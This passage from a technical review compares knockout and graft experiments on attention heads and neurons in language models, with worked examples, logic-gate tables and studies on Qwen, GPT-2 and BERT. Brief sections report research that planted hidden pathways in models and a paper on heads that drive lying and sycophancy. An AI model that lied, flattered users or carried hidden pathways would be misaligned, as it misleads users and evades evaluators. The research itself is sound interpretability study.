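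The two groups disagree less about the MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed the answer in 70% of cases through the residual stream and in 4% through the MLP. They concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name order.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce activations unlike any the model produces on real inputs. The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. A whole-head graft, like a knockout that uses an activation from another prompt, could also create an unusual state, although Grant and colleagues did not test this case.

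Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often grafts work through hidden pathways by planting some in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers did not change. The researchers then trained DAS on the modified models. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successful grafts on a gendered-pronoun task worked mainly through them. Measuring how far the grafted activation lay from natural ones did not reveal these cases. On GPT-2, a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of such grafts from nearly all to under 5%.

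Unmodified models gave less cause for concern. At most 0.8% of successful grafts in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on later units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task, but only for a version of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. These figures could be too low, because the check often misses pathways whose units all stay within their normal range.

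Grafting a head's whole output avoids searching for a direction, and it was this search that led DAS to the planted pathways. Makelov and colleagues also note that replacing a whole component cannot separate two parts of its activation that normally cancel out. They recommend doing grafts along a direction in the residual stream and checking how later components use the result.

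## Why redundancy hides knockouts more than grafts

A knockout removes a head's contribution but leaves every other component with the information that determines the answer, so the answer stays the same if another component can do the same job. A graft puts the head's output into a run where the other components lack that information, so they are less able to duplicate its contribution. This is the reason to expect redundancy to hide knockouts more than grafts, but whether it does depends on how the components combine and what information the corrupted prompt preserves. Calculations marked "worked here" do not come from a published source.

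### Four runs and one identity

Let $f(a, b)$ be the model's score, such as the logit difference. Set $a$ to 1 if component A has its clean output and to 0 if it has its corrupted output, and define $b$ in the same way for component B. The loss from knocking out A and the gain from grafting it are

$$K = f(1,1) - f(0,1), \qquad G = f(1,0) - f(0,0)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives (worked here)

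$$G - K = -[\,f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)\,]$$

The bracket is the interaction between the two components. It measures how much more A adds when B has its clean output than when B does not. If it is negative, each component makes the other less useful. The components are then what economists call substitutes, and the graft has a larger effect than the knockout. If the bracket is positive, the components are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful, and the knockout has the larger effect.

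The identity also holds exactly for a head in a full-sized model, however many later components respond. Let $b$ stand for everything else in the run, so that $f(0,1)$ is the score on the clean prompt with the head's corrupted output, and $f(1,0)$ is the score on the corrupted prompt with its clean output. The identity requires the knockout to use the head's activation from the corrupted run. If the knockout uses zero or a mean instead, $G - K$ also depends on the choice of replacement.

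With only two components, knocking out B lowers the score by $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$, and grafting A raises it by $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. These add up to the whole gap between the clean and corrupted scores, $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$ (derived here). For a given gap, a larger gain from grafting A therefore means a smaller loss from knocking out B. If grafting A closes 90% of the gap, knocking out B loses only the remaining 10%.

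### AND and OR

Logic gates give the extreme cases. An OR gate is on if at least one input is on, and an AND gate is on only if both are. The table also includes a case in which each component supplies half of the score.

| Rule | $f(1,1)$ | $f(0,1)$ | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,0)$ | Knockout loss | Graft gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

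Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit in which A and B feed a third component, C, and only C connects to the output. If either input is enough for C, knocking out components one at a time finds only C, while grafting them one at a time finds all three. If C needs both inputs, knockouts find all three components and grafts find only C.

The two directions are easy to confuse. Bereska and Gavves (2024) give the same rule in the text of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* but reverse it in the caption of the accompanying diagram.

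Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, base a circuit-finding method on this difference. They add a third gate, ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently. They argue that knockouts recover every input of AND and ADDER gates, while grafts recover every input of OR and ADDER gates. Running both searches therefore lets them assign each connection to an OR gate if only grafts recover it, an AND gate if only knockouts do, and an ADDER gate if both do.

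Most methods for finding circuits use knockouts, and OR gates make the results of these methods depend on chance. Suppose a search tests connections one by one and permanently removes any whose loss does no harm. It removes the first input of an OR gate because the second still works. Removing the second would now break the gate, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with the second input, it would have kept the first. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and found that circuits from knockouts alone varied more between seeds than circuits from both knockouts and grafts.

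They checked their classification on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, but this is partly because they had chosen those connections from the ones that knockouts failed to find.

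The gates' inputs are more informative. In the circuits from one of their search methods, the inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from components with the same role in the task, while the inputs to AND gates typically came from components with different roles. We would expect this if components that do the same job can replace one another and successive steps of a computation depend on one another.

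The frequency of each gate is less clear. One search method found nearly equal numbers of connections for the three gates, while another found mostly ADDER connections. The classification also assumes that the knockout and graft circuits should contain equally many connections. If one circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections are mislabeled. Chen and colleagues did find that ADDER gates, for which knockouts and grafts should agree, contribute considerably more to the output than the other two.

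### Parallel redundancy

Parallel redundancy, where several components do the same job at once without affecting one another, does not by itself hide the effects of knockouts more than those of grafts. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the logit difference in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run, where the logit difference is zero. The probabilities below are calculated here and assume that the model chooses only between the two names.

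| Heads with their clean output | Logit difference | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| One | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |

A knockout lowers the logit difference by 4, and a graft raises it by 4. But the knockout lowers the probability by only 0.018, while the graft raises it by 0.482. The heads behave identically in both measurements, so the graft's larger effect on probability comes entirely from the metric. The probability cannot rise much further once one head has brought it close to 1.

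The same metric can make the knockout's effect look larger. If the logit difference is −8 in the corrupted run and the two heads together raise it to 0, a graft moves the probability from 0.0003 to 0.018, while a knockout moves it from 0.5 to 0.018. The knockout's effect is now larger by the same margin as before. Researchers comparing grafts with knockouts therefore need a metric that adds up contributions evenly, such as the logit difference.

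Saturation can also happen inside the model, where changing the metric does not help. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that both activate a third. Either one alone brings the third close to its maximum, so removing just one changes little.

The two neurons can have different functions. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, the other detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the first two could look interchangeable. Mueller recommends varied data because other questions might reveal the difference.

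The softmax inside an attention head can have the same effect. In Edin and colleagues' example, two positions have the same value, and removing one attention score changes nothing. If both scores were removed, restoring either one would bring back the full output, so the pair forms an exact OR gate (worked here).

It is uncertain how often this matters for whole heads. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up. When they do, knocking out one component still has a measurable effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found don't settle the question, because their classification doesn't distinguish components that saturate a later one from backups that respond to damage.

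### Serial redundancy

The case for grafts is stronger when a later component acts only if an earlier one fails. Suppose a head writes 2.0 toward "Mary", and a backup replaces 70% of that when the head's contribution is missing. The backup can do this only if the run contains the information that makes "Mary" the answer. Let $h$ be 1 if the head has its clean output, and let $s$ be 1 if the backup has this information. Then (worked here)

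$$\mathrm{LD} = 2.0\,h + 1.4\,s\,(1 - h)$$

In the clean run, $h$ and $s$ are both 1 and the logit difference is 2.0. Knocking out the head lowers it to 1.4, a loss of 0.6. In a corrupted run with three unrelated names, $h$, $s$ and the logit difference are all 0. Grafting the head raises the logit difference to 2.0, the head's full contribution.

When repair is complete, a knockout has no effect on the output. In the toy example from McGrath and colleagues, the backup supplies the input $u$ whenever the component's output $x$ differs from it, so it fully replaces what the knockout removes. If $x = 1$ is instead grafted into a run with $u = 0$, the backup responds but supplies only $u$, which is zero. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the graft reveals the whole effect (calculated for this report).

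Researchers disagree about how seriously partial repair hides a head. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 30% of the original effect still relatively large, so the head usually remains visible. Mueller points out that researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, and a head that loses 70% of its effect could fall below it. Mueller also rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

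The graft keeps its advantage only if the corruption also removes the backup's information. Suppose the corruption affects the head but leaves the backup's information intact. The backup then already supplies 1.4 in the corrupted run and stops once the graft restores the head, so the graft gains only 0.6, as much as the knockout loses. The recovery score would still be 100%, because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is also 0.6 (worked here).

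Neither a knockout nor a graft reveals the backup, because the backup writes almost nothing in the clean run, so there is almost nothing to remove or copy. Mueller notes that a search would have to remove the original component before it could find the backup. He also writes that simple ablation would find the original component, but this is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its removal.

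### Mirror-image prompts

The advantage disappears when the clean and corrupted prompts are mirror images, as they are after a name swap. Suppose the correct answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt X and "John" for the corrupted prompt X′. Grafting means running the model on X′ with the head's output from X and measuring how far the logit difference moves toward "Mary".

If we exchange the labels, X′ becomes the clean prompt, X the corrupted one, and "John" the right answer. The knockout then runs the model on X′ with the head's output from X, which is the same run as the graft. The movement toward "Mary" that was a gain in the graft is now a loss for "John", so the two numbers are equal (worked here).

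If a dataset contains every pair of prompts in both orders, the average graft gain therefore equals the average knockout loss, whatever happens inside the model, although the two can differ for individual pairs. The interaction term averages to zero even in a model with many backup heads, so comparing the two averages on such a dataset cannot reveal redundancy.

Redundancy may still hide the head, but now equally in both directions. How much it hides depends on what triggers the backup. The backup might respond whenever the stream lacks the name that the prompt calls for, or only when no earlier head has copied any name. The table gives results calculated here for both cases, using the head that writes 2.0 and assuming 70% repair whenever the backup responds. Each effect is listed with its share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

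| Corrupted prompt | Backup responds when | Knockout loss | Graft gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated names | The right name is missing | 0.6 (30%) | 2.0 (100%) |
| Unrelated names | No name has been copied | 2.0 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) |
| Name swap | The right name is missing | 1.2 (30%) | 1.2 (30%) |
| Name swap | No name has been copied | 4.0 (100%) | 4.0 (100%) |

After a name swap, the head writes 2.0 toward "John" instead of 2.0 toward "Mary", a direct loss of 4.0. A backup that activates when the right name hasn't been copied offsets 2.8 of this, leaving a loss of 1.2. A backup that activates only when no name has been copied stays inactive, so the full 4.0 reaches the output. The same happens in a knockout that uses an activation from a prompt with unrelated names, because that activation also carries a copied name.

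The graft has the advantage in only one of the four cases. It is unclear which case applies to real backup heads, because the evidence on what triggers them is mixed. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 small's weights suggests that a head copying "John" would turn backup heads toward "Mary", as in the rows where the right name is missing. But in their experiments, most backup heads hardly depended on the direction that raises the copied name's logit, so the trigger may be less specific.

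The choice of metric can also make a knockout and its mirror-image graft look different. Suppose two heads each write 4 toward the right name and, after a name swap, 4 toward the wrong one. The logit difference is 8 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and 0 after either experiment, so it changes by 8 in both directions. But the log probability of "Mary" falls by only 0.69 in the knockout and rises by 7.31 in the graft (calculated for this report). The mirror argument doesn't apply to log probability because it requires a score that changes sign when the two answers are swapped.

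### Heads that need something the corrupted run lacks

Grafting into a prompt with unrelated names helps to reveal the Name Movers, but it can hide the heads that direct them. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, make the Name Movers attend less to "John". If a researcher copies the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs into a run whose prompt contains only the names Alice, Bob and Carol, the Name Movers cannot copy "Mary", because that name is not in the prompt. The graft should therefore recover little, even though the model needs the S-Inhibition Heads in the clean run (worked here).

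In the identity, the S-Inhibition Heads and the presence of "Mary" are complements. A name swap leaves "Mary" in the prompt, so the heads' signal can still act on it. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from name-swapped prompts, the model's preference reversed almost completely. By the mirror argument, the opposite graft should move the logit difference about as far in the other direction.

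No single corrupted prompt gives grafts the advantage for every head. A broad corruption can remove the information a backup would use, which makes grafts of late, redundant heads more revealing. It also removes what earlier heads need to have an effect. Narrow prompts make grafts more sensitive, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that they also make knockouts less sensitive.

### Erasure and normalisation

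An eraser that responds the same way in both runs hides as much of a head's direct effect in a graft as in a knockout. In the earlier example, an MLP responds to a head's $x$ with $-0.7x$, so a knockout loses $0.3x$. Grafting the head adds both contributions and gains $0.3x$. The interaction is zero, although the head's direct effect has size $x$ in each case (worked here).

Copy suppression is different because it needs an earlier occurrence of the predicted token in the text. If a Name Mover writes 2.0 toward "Mary" and copy suppression responds with −0.6, the clean logit difference is 1.4, and knocking out the Name Mover removes all of it. In a corrupted prompt with unrelated names, "Mary" does not occur, so the suppressing head has nothing to attend to. The graft would raise the logit difference from 0 to 2.0, a recovery score of 143% (calculated here). After a name swap, "Mary" is still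 in the prompt, so suppression can respond to the graft too.

Normalisation distorts a graft less when the logit starts near zero. In the earlier example, the right token already had a logit of 10, so a 2% change in scale reduced the knockout's loss from 0.5 to 0.31. If a graft directly adds 0.5 to a logit of zero and the scale shrinks all contributions by 2%, the logit rises by $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$.

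The right token's logit is not always near zero in the corrupted run, because a sentence that calls for a name may raise the logits of all names, including "Mary". The logit difference is a safer measure, since it should average zero when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names instead, the logit difference starts about as far below zero as it is above zero in the clean run, so normalisation distorts both directions equally.

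### The but-for test and actual causality

Philosophers and lawyers face the same problem when they ask what caused an event. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under this test, an act is the cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Researchers apply the same test to a head when they knock it out.

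The test fails when causes are redundant. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. If both rocks hit at once, which is called overdetermination, the bottle would still have broken if either person had not thrown, so the test implies that neither throw was a cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first and leaves Billy's nothing to hit, the case is called preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a case where two routes might each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and something prevents the other from operating.

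Two heads that saturate a later component fit the concept of overdetermination. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. But the boundary between the two concepts is not settled. Dyrkolbotn notes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) that their exact meaning tends to remain elusive, and proposes formal definitions.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact model is responsible for an output, or the circuits that compensate after that layer is removed. They suggest using the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the theory's central definition.

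The original version, by Halpern and Pearl, applies the but-for test under an imagined change in circumstances. Without Billy's throw, the bottle would have broken if Suzy threw and survived if she didn't. A graft measures the same kind of difference, $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ (worked here). This comparison alone would also count Billy's throw as a cause, so Halpern and Pearl record whose rock actually hit the bottle and restrict which changes count. A graft avoids the corresponding mistake of counting a silent backup as a cause because the backup's clean output contains almost nothing to copy.

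Halpern's modified version lets an investigator hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause. For a Name Mover, this means holding the backup heads at their clean outputs while replacing the Name Mover's output. If every later component stays fixed, the result is the head's direct effect (worked here). *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified version for neural networks, partly because it avoids known problems with preemption.

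This clearly answers McGrath and colleagues' question in the simplest case, where the Name Mover caused the answer and the silent backup did not. The definition works less well for erasure. In their toy model of complete erasure, a later component, the eraser, always cancels $x$, so changing $x$ alone never affects the output. But removing $x$ while holding the eraser at its actual value would change the output, so the modified definition counts $x$ as a cause of the zero output (worked here). The direct effect has the same weakness.

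When an answer is overdetermined, changing it requires changing several components together. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one while holding the other at its actual value leaves the answer intact. Under Halpern's modified definition, the cause is then the pair, and each head is only part of it. A researcher could confirm this by knocking out both. The original definition would count each head as a cause by itself, which agrees with the graft. Halpern judges the definitions by how useful their answers are in standard examples and does not claim to prove any of them correct.

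## Experiments that knocked out and grafted the same components

Several studies have run both experiments on the same components. In some, the graft restores most of the answer while the knockout has almost no effect, which is the pattern a backup would produce. But the two experiments usually differ in more than whether they knock out or graft a component. They may also use different replacement values, scores or denominators, and any of these can make the results differ even without redundancy.

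### One attention layer in Qwen1.5-1.8B

The sharpest contrast between knocking out and grafting comes from a small experiment that a self-described newcomer to the field posted on a forum in 2026. The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B, a chat model with 24 layers, and a single pair of prompts. Each prompt lists four fruits and then names three of them, so the model should output the fourth, which is mango in the clean prompt and orange in the corrupted one. The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 in the clean run and −10.72 in the corrupted run.

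Grafting layer 12's attention output closed 79.9% of this gap. Zeroing the same output in the clean run preserved 92.6% of the logit difference. The newcomer concluded that the layer is redundant under normal conditions and becomes necessary when the input is corrupted.

The two percentages have different denominators. The knockout lowered the value of 9.35 by 7.4%, or about 0.7, which is 3% of the gap used to measure the graft. On this common scale, the contrast is even larger, at 3% against 80% (calculated here).

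The two experiments differed in more than direction. The graft inserted a real activation, while the knockout inserted zeros, which remove the push toward "Mango" without adding one toward "Orange". Because the two prompts are mirror images, the average gain and the average loss over the two orders would have been equal if both experiments had used real activations. The contrast must therefore come from the zeros, from something peculiar to this one ordering, or from both.

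Zeroing the layer in the corrupted run moved the logit difference to 0.08, almost zero. This removed the model's preference for "Orange", the correct answer to the corrupted prompt. The post presents the result as evidence that the layer is the only remaining path for the correct signal. But zeroing used no information from the clean run, and it still scores 54% on the recovery scale, about two thirds of the graft's score (calculated for this report).

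Comparing the two zeroing results gives a better idea of how redundant the layer is. With the layer zeroed, the logit difference is about 8.7 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one. The prompts still differ by 8.6, compared with 20.1 in the intact model, so the rest of the model preserves about 43% of the distinction (this report's calculation). The layer looks expendable on one prompt but essential on the other, and one pair of prompts isn't enough to tell which result is typical.

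Most of the graft's effect comes from two of the layer's 16 heads. Heads 4 and 9 recovered 17.2% each when grafted alone and 74.8% when grafted together, so each has a much larger effect when the other also has its clean output. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another, so their outputs must be combined later, for example in the layer's MLP. The post instead suggests that one head's output becomes input for the other.

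Head 4's direct effect in favor of "Mango" over "Orange" differed by only about 0.23 between the two runs, while grafting the head raised the logit difference by about 3.5. If the two figures are on the same scale, nearly all of the head's effect passes through later layers (this report's calculation).

### Heads that choose diagnosis codes

A much larger experiment allows closer comparisons. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt lists 5,651 possible codes, and the model writes each code, such as N18.9, one character at a time, so every choice is a single token.

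Saha Roy distinguished three kinds of choice. The first is the code's first letter, which selects a broad clinical area. The second is the later characters, which narrow it down. The third is the character that separates a code from a similar one mentioned earlier in the model's reasoning, such as the 9 in N18.9 after N18.1.

The margin for each choice is the logit of the character the model wrote minus a combined logit for its competitors. For the knockout, Saha Roy replaced the outputs of a set of heads at that token with their averages over the same summary, and measured the fraction of the margin this removed. A fraction above 1 means the model no longer favours the character.

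The graft inserted the same heads' clean outputs, along with the clean run's token, into a run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had made a different choice of the same kind. A recovery of 1 means the set restored the full clean margin, as grafting all 1,600 heads does. The table gives medians over summaries.

| Heads in the set | First letter: knockout | First letter: graft | Later characters: knockout | Later characters: graft | Similar codes: knockout | Similar codes: graft |
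|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Grafting random sets of heads of the same sizes recovered at most 0.09 of the margin. Knocking them out destroyed at most 0.09 of the margin, except for sets of 100 heads on later characters, where it destroyed 0.26. The selected heads therefore matter in both experiments.

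The table doesn't show which experiment had the larger effect, because the denominators differ. For the first letter, the clean margin was typically about 6.0, and the other patient's summary favoured a different letter by about 8.7. Knocking out the top eight heads therefore lowered the margin by about 3.7, while grafting them gained about 9.9. As shares of the same 14.7 gap, these effects are roughly 25% and 67%. These figures are calculated here from medians, so they are only approximate.

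This difference could arise without redundancy. Averaging only removes a push toward the other patient's letter, whereas the graft also adds a push toward the clean letter. As with the name swap, the graft would therefore have about twice the effect even if every head acted independently. Just making the model assign equal probability to the 25 possible letters would score nearly 40% (calculated for this report).

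The choices between similar codes avoid much of this problem because they have only one competing character, and the other patient's summary barely favours either. The typical clean margin was 3.4 and the typical gap was 3.1, so the two denominators nearly match. The results are also close, at 0.63 against 0.69 for eight heads and 0.86 against 0.85 for 40. This is the fairest comparison in the study, and it shows no consistent advantage for grafts. It is still inexact because the graft results leave out the 29% of these choices where the gap was smaller than 1.

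Saha Roy's method of selecting heads also limits what the study can show about redundancy. Saha Roy ranked heads by their measured or estimated knockout effect, so a head whose loss the model fully compensates for would rank low and might never be tested by grafting. Backup heads would rank low for the same reason, so Gong and colleagues rank heads again after removing the primary ones.

In the study, which set of heads looks better sometimes depends on whether they are knocked out or grafted. For the first letter, Saha Roy compared eight heads chosen across all summaries with eight chosen separately for each summary. Knocking out the two sets destroyed almost the same share of the margin, 0.62 and 0.63, but grafting recovered 0.67 with the heads chosen across all summaries and only 0.45 with those chosen for each summary. A typical summary has only 19 first-letter choices, so a ranking based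 on one summary may include heads that happened to matter there but do not generally carry the choice.

Even the sets of heads with high recovery scores depend on the rest of the model. When Saha Roy kept only each summary's top-ranked heads and replaced all the others with their averages, the model favoured the wrong character at every set size, from 3 to 100 heads.

### Neurons that detect AI-written text

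Grafting a component can have a strong effect while knocking it out has a weak one, even where self-repair is impossible. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the internal signals that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They studied single numbers in BERT's activations, which they call neurons, rather than attention heads.

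Blicharz and Grunwald classified text as human or AI with a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on 768 neuron values from each of BERT's 12 layers, 9,216 in all. A second probe, trained to use few inputs, selected between 53 and 92 of these neurons. They repeated this for six text generators, including GPT-4 and Cohere's Command model.

They then replaced the selected neurons in three ways:

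| Change to the selected neurons | Result across the six generators |
|---|---|
| Values from AI text copied into human text | 1.07–8.15% of human texts relabelled as AI |
| Values from human text copied into AI text | 0.65–5.74% of AI texts relabelled as human |
| Average values put into both kinds of text | Accuracy falls by 0.03–0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 for Cohere |

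In the first experiment, copying in the selected neurons changed the label 10 to 16 times as often as copying in random ones. In the second, it did so 7 to 12 times as often. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's AI predictions, and that the signal is easy to inject but hard to erase.

The neurons are sufficient only in a weak sense, since at least 91% of human texts kept their original label after the graft. In a separate test, a probe trained on only 45 to 62 of these neurons reached 86.5–97.2% accuracy, which is better evidence that they carry the signal.

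The edits changed the probe's input after BERT had finished its computation, so no later layer could respond. The probe's score is also a weighted sum of its inputs. If $w_i$ is the weight on neuron $i$, $z_i$ its value and $v_i$ the replacement, the score changes by

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(v_i - z_i)$$

where $S$ is the selected set. Copying from AI into human text and copying from human into AI text therefore shift the average score by the same amount in opposite directions. The average values lie halfway between the two classes, because half of the texts were human, so averaging shifts each class only half as far (worked here).

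The small fall in accuracy reflects parallel redundancy. More than 9,000 other neurons still feed the probe, and most texts stay on the correct side of its threshold. The fall also shows only the net change in errors, so labels that averaging corrects can offset labels it makes wrong.

The two copying experiments give a closer comparison of the two directions, since both use real activations and count changed labels. If the AI text is the clean input, copying AI values into human text is the graft and copying human values into AI text is the knockout. The graft changed somewhat more labels, but the difference is far smaller than comparing the graft with averaging would suggest.

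Blicharz and Grunwald attribute the remaining difference to the AI signal in the unedited neurons. But in the other experiment, the unedited neurons carry an equally relevant human signal. The difference could also arise because human texts lie closer to the probe's threshold than AI texts do.

### Mismatched scores and thresholds

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shows that a knockout with no effect is hard to interpret when the graft is scored differently. The paper studies heads that contribute to both lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy). It measures the knockout, done by mean replacement, by how often the model agrees, and the graft, done by patching, by a logit difference.

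In one model of about 70 billion parameters, the set contained 57 of 5,120 heads. Patching them shifted the logit difference by 0.31, but mean replacement had no detectable effect on agreement, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. In another case, patching shifted the logit difference by 3.73, compared with 0.12 for random heads, and mean replacement again had no effect. The paper attributes this result to the agreement rate having already reached a ceiling. Measuring both experiments by the logit difference would help separate the two explanations.

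A threshold can produce the same pattern in a purely additive system. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any one of several components can reverse a decision even though deleting any one of them cannot. In its example, the decision's score is −1, and deleting a component raises the score by only 0.5, so it stays negative and the decision doesn't change.

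Patching can change the score more than ablation because it removes a component's contribution and also adds one from the other prompt. If patching replaces a contribution of −0.5 with a hypothetical contribution of +1, the score rises from −1 to +0.5 and the decision reverses. In this example, no component responds to any other, so the two tests can disagree without a backup.

Ablation and patching can also point to different layers of a model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching had its largest effect in layer 6. For heads 0 and 1, both effects peaked in layers 12 and 13 on one of the datasets.

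### Heads that do not carry a computation to another prompt

Some heads seem important by several measures but still fail when moved to a different prompt, which is the strongest evidence against reading too much into these tests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, or calculations with dates or times.

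Quirke collected four kinds of evidence for each head or group of heads:

1. **Necessity.** Zeroing the head at every token lowers the log probability of the right answer, and does so more for one type of task than for the others.
2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read the type of task from the head's output.
3. **Restoration.** After the head is zeroed, putting back its own clean output at some positions repairs the damage.
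4. **Transfer.** Copying the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for the opposite one makes the model carry out the first operation.

In Qwen, for example, zeroing the five heads selected for time calculations lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875. Restoring the clean output of the leading head, L0H0, across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied L0H0's output from a prompt that adds hours to a time into one that subtracts them, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209.

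Without controls, this would look like a successful transfer of addition. Quirke used several controls to check what the copied output was actually carrying:

- The **same-computation control** copies from a prompt with different wording or details that asks for the same operation as the target. An equally large change in the scores means that the effect does not depend on the operation.
- The **same-answer control** copies from a prompt with a different operation but the same answer. If this has a similar effect, the head may be carrying the answer or some broader feature of the prompt.
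- The **same-prompt control** copies the target's own clean output back into it. Any change would point to a fault in the procedure.
- The **matched-random control** makes a random change of the same size, to test whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect.

For L0H0 in Qwen, the same-computation control raised the score by 1.338, more than the supposed transfer did. Scores for implausible answers also rose. The head's output carried over something general about the source prompt rather than addition in particular.

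Other heads had hardly any effect on the source prompt's answer, although restoring them had repaired nearly all of the damage:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by restoring it over the prompt | Change in the source answer's log probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
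| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 |

The last head also failed its control. Transfer moved the source answer 0.236 closer to overtaking the right answer, but copying from a prompt for the same comparison moved it by 0.279.

Restoration is weak evidence of sufficiency. It grafts a head's output into a run on the same prompt where only the zeroed heads are missing, so restoring the output at every position would undo that head's knockout. But restoration can show where the output is needed. Restoring L23H12, a Qwen head for arithmetic, repaired all the damage when done at the answer and only 2% when done over the prompt.

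Setting head outputs to zero in the knockouts may explain part of the gap between necessity and transfer. Zeroing removes a head's average output and any information the two matched prompts share, such as the numbers to compare, while copying between the prompts leaves these almost unchanged. A head that supplies a constant offset or reads those numbers could therefore pass the first three tests and have no effect in the fourth. Repeating the knockouts with activations from the opposite prompt would test this.

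A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the operation either. The target prompt explicitly specifies the opposite operation, and all the other heads can still use that instruction. Their outputs could outweigh the copied signal, just as a backup can counteract a graft between name-swapped prompts.

Quirke's positive controls support this caution. Adding a known task vector, a direction computed from examples of a task, raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar edit overrode the request in 94% of cases, but only one of three training runs produced a model with a compact enough signal to test.

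Quirke also ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the earlier head tests lack complete confidence intervals. The results show that the four kinds of evidence can disagree, but they do not rule out that some heads carry a reusable operation.

For sufficiency claims, a high recovery score therefore does not show what the head supplied. The heads in Saha Roy's experiment can move a chosen character into another patient's summary, which is a real causal effect. But they act when the model writes the character, so their outputs may carry only the choice, not the reasoning behind it. Showing that a head performs an operation requires a transfer to new inputs where a different answer would be correct, and the transfer must outperform controls like Quirke's.

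### Comparing the two directions fairly

To measure the effect of direction alone, researchers would have to use the same heads, token positions and prompt pairs in both experiments. The knockout should replace the head's activation with the one from the corrupted run, since the graft also uses a real activation.

Ahmad and colleagues put replacement values on a common scale, measured against the gap between a unit's activations on two opposite statements. Zeros and averages changed the units by different amounts, and some of these values lay outside the range the model normally produces, so replacing zeros with averages would not be enough.

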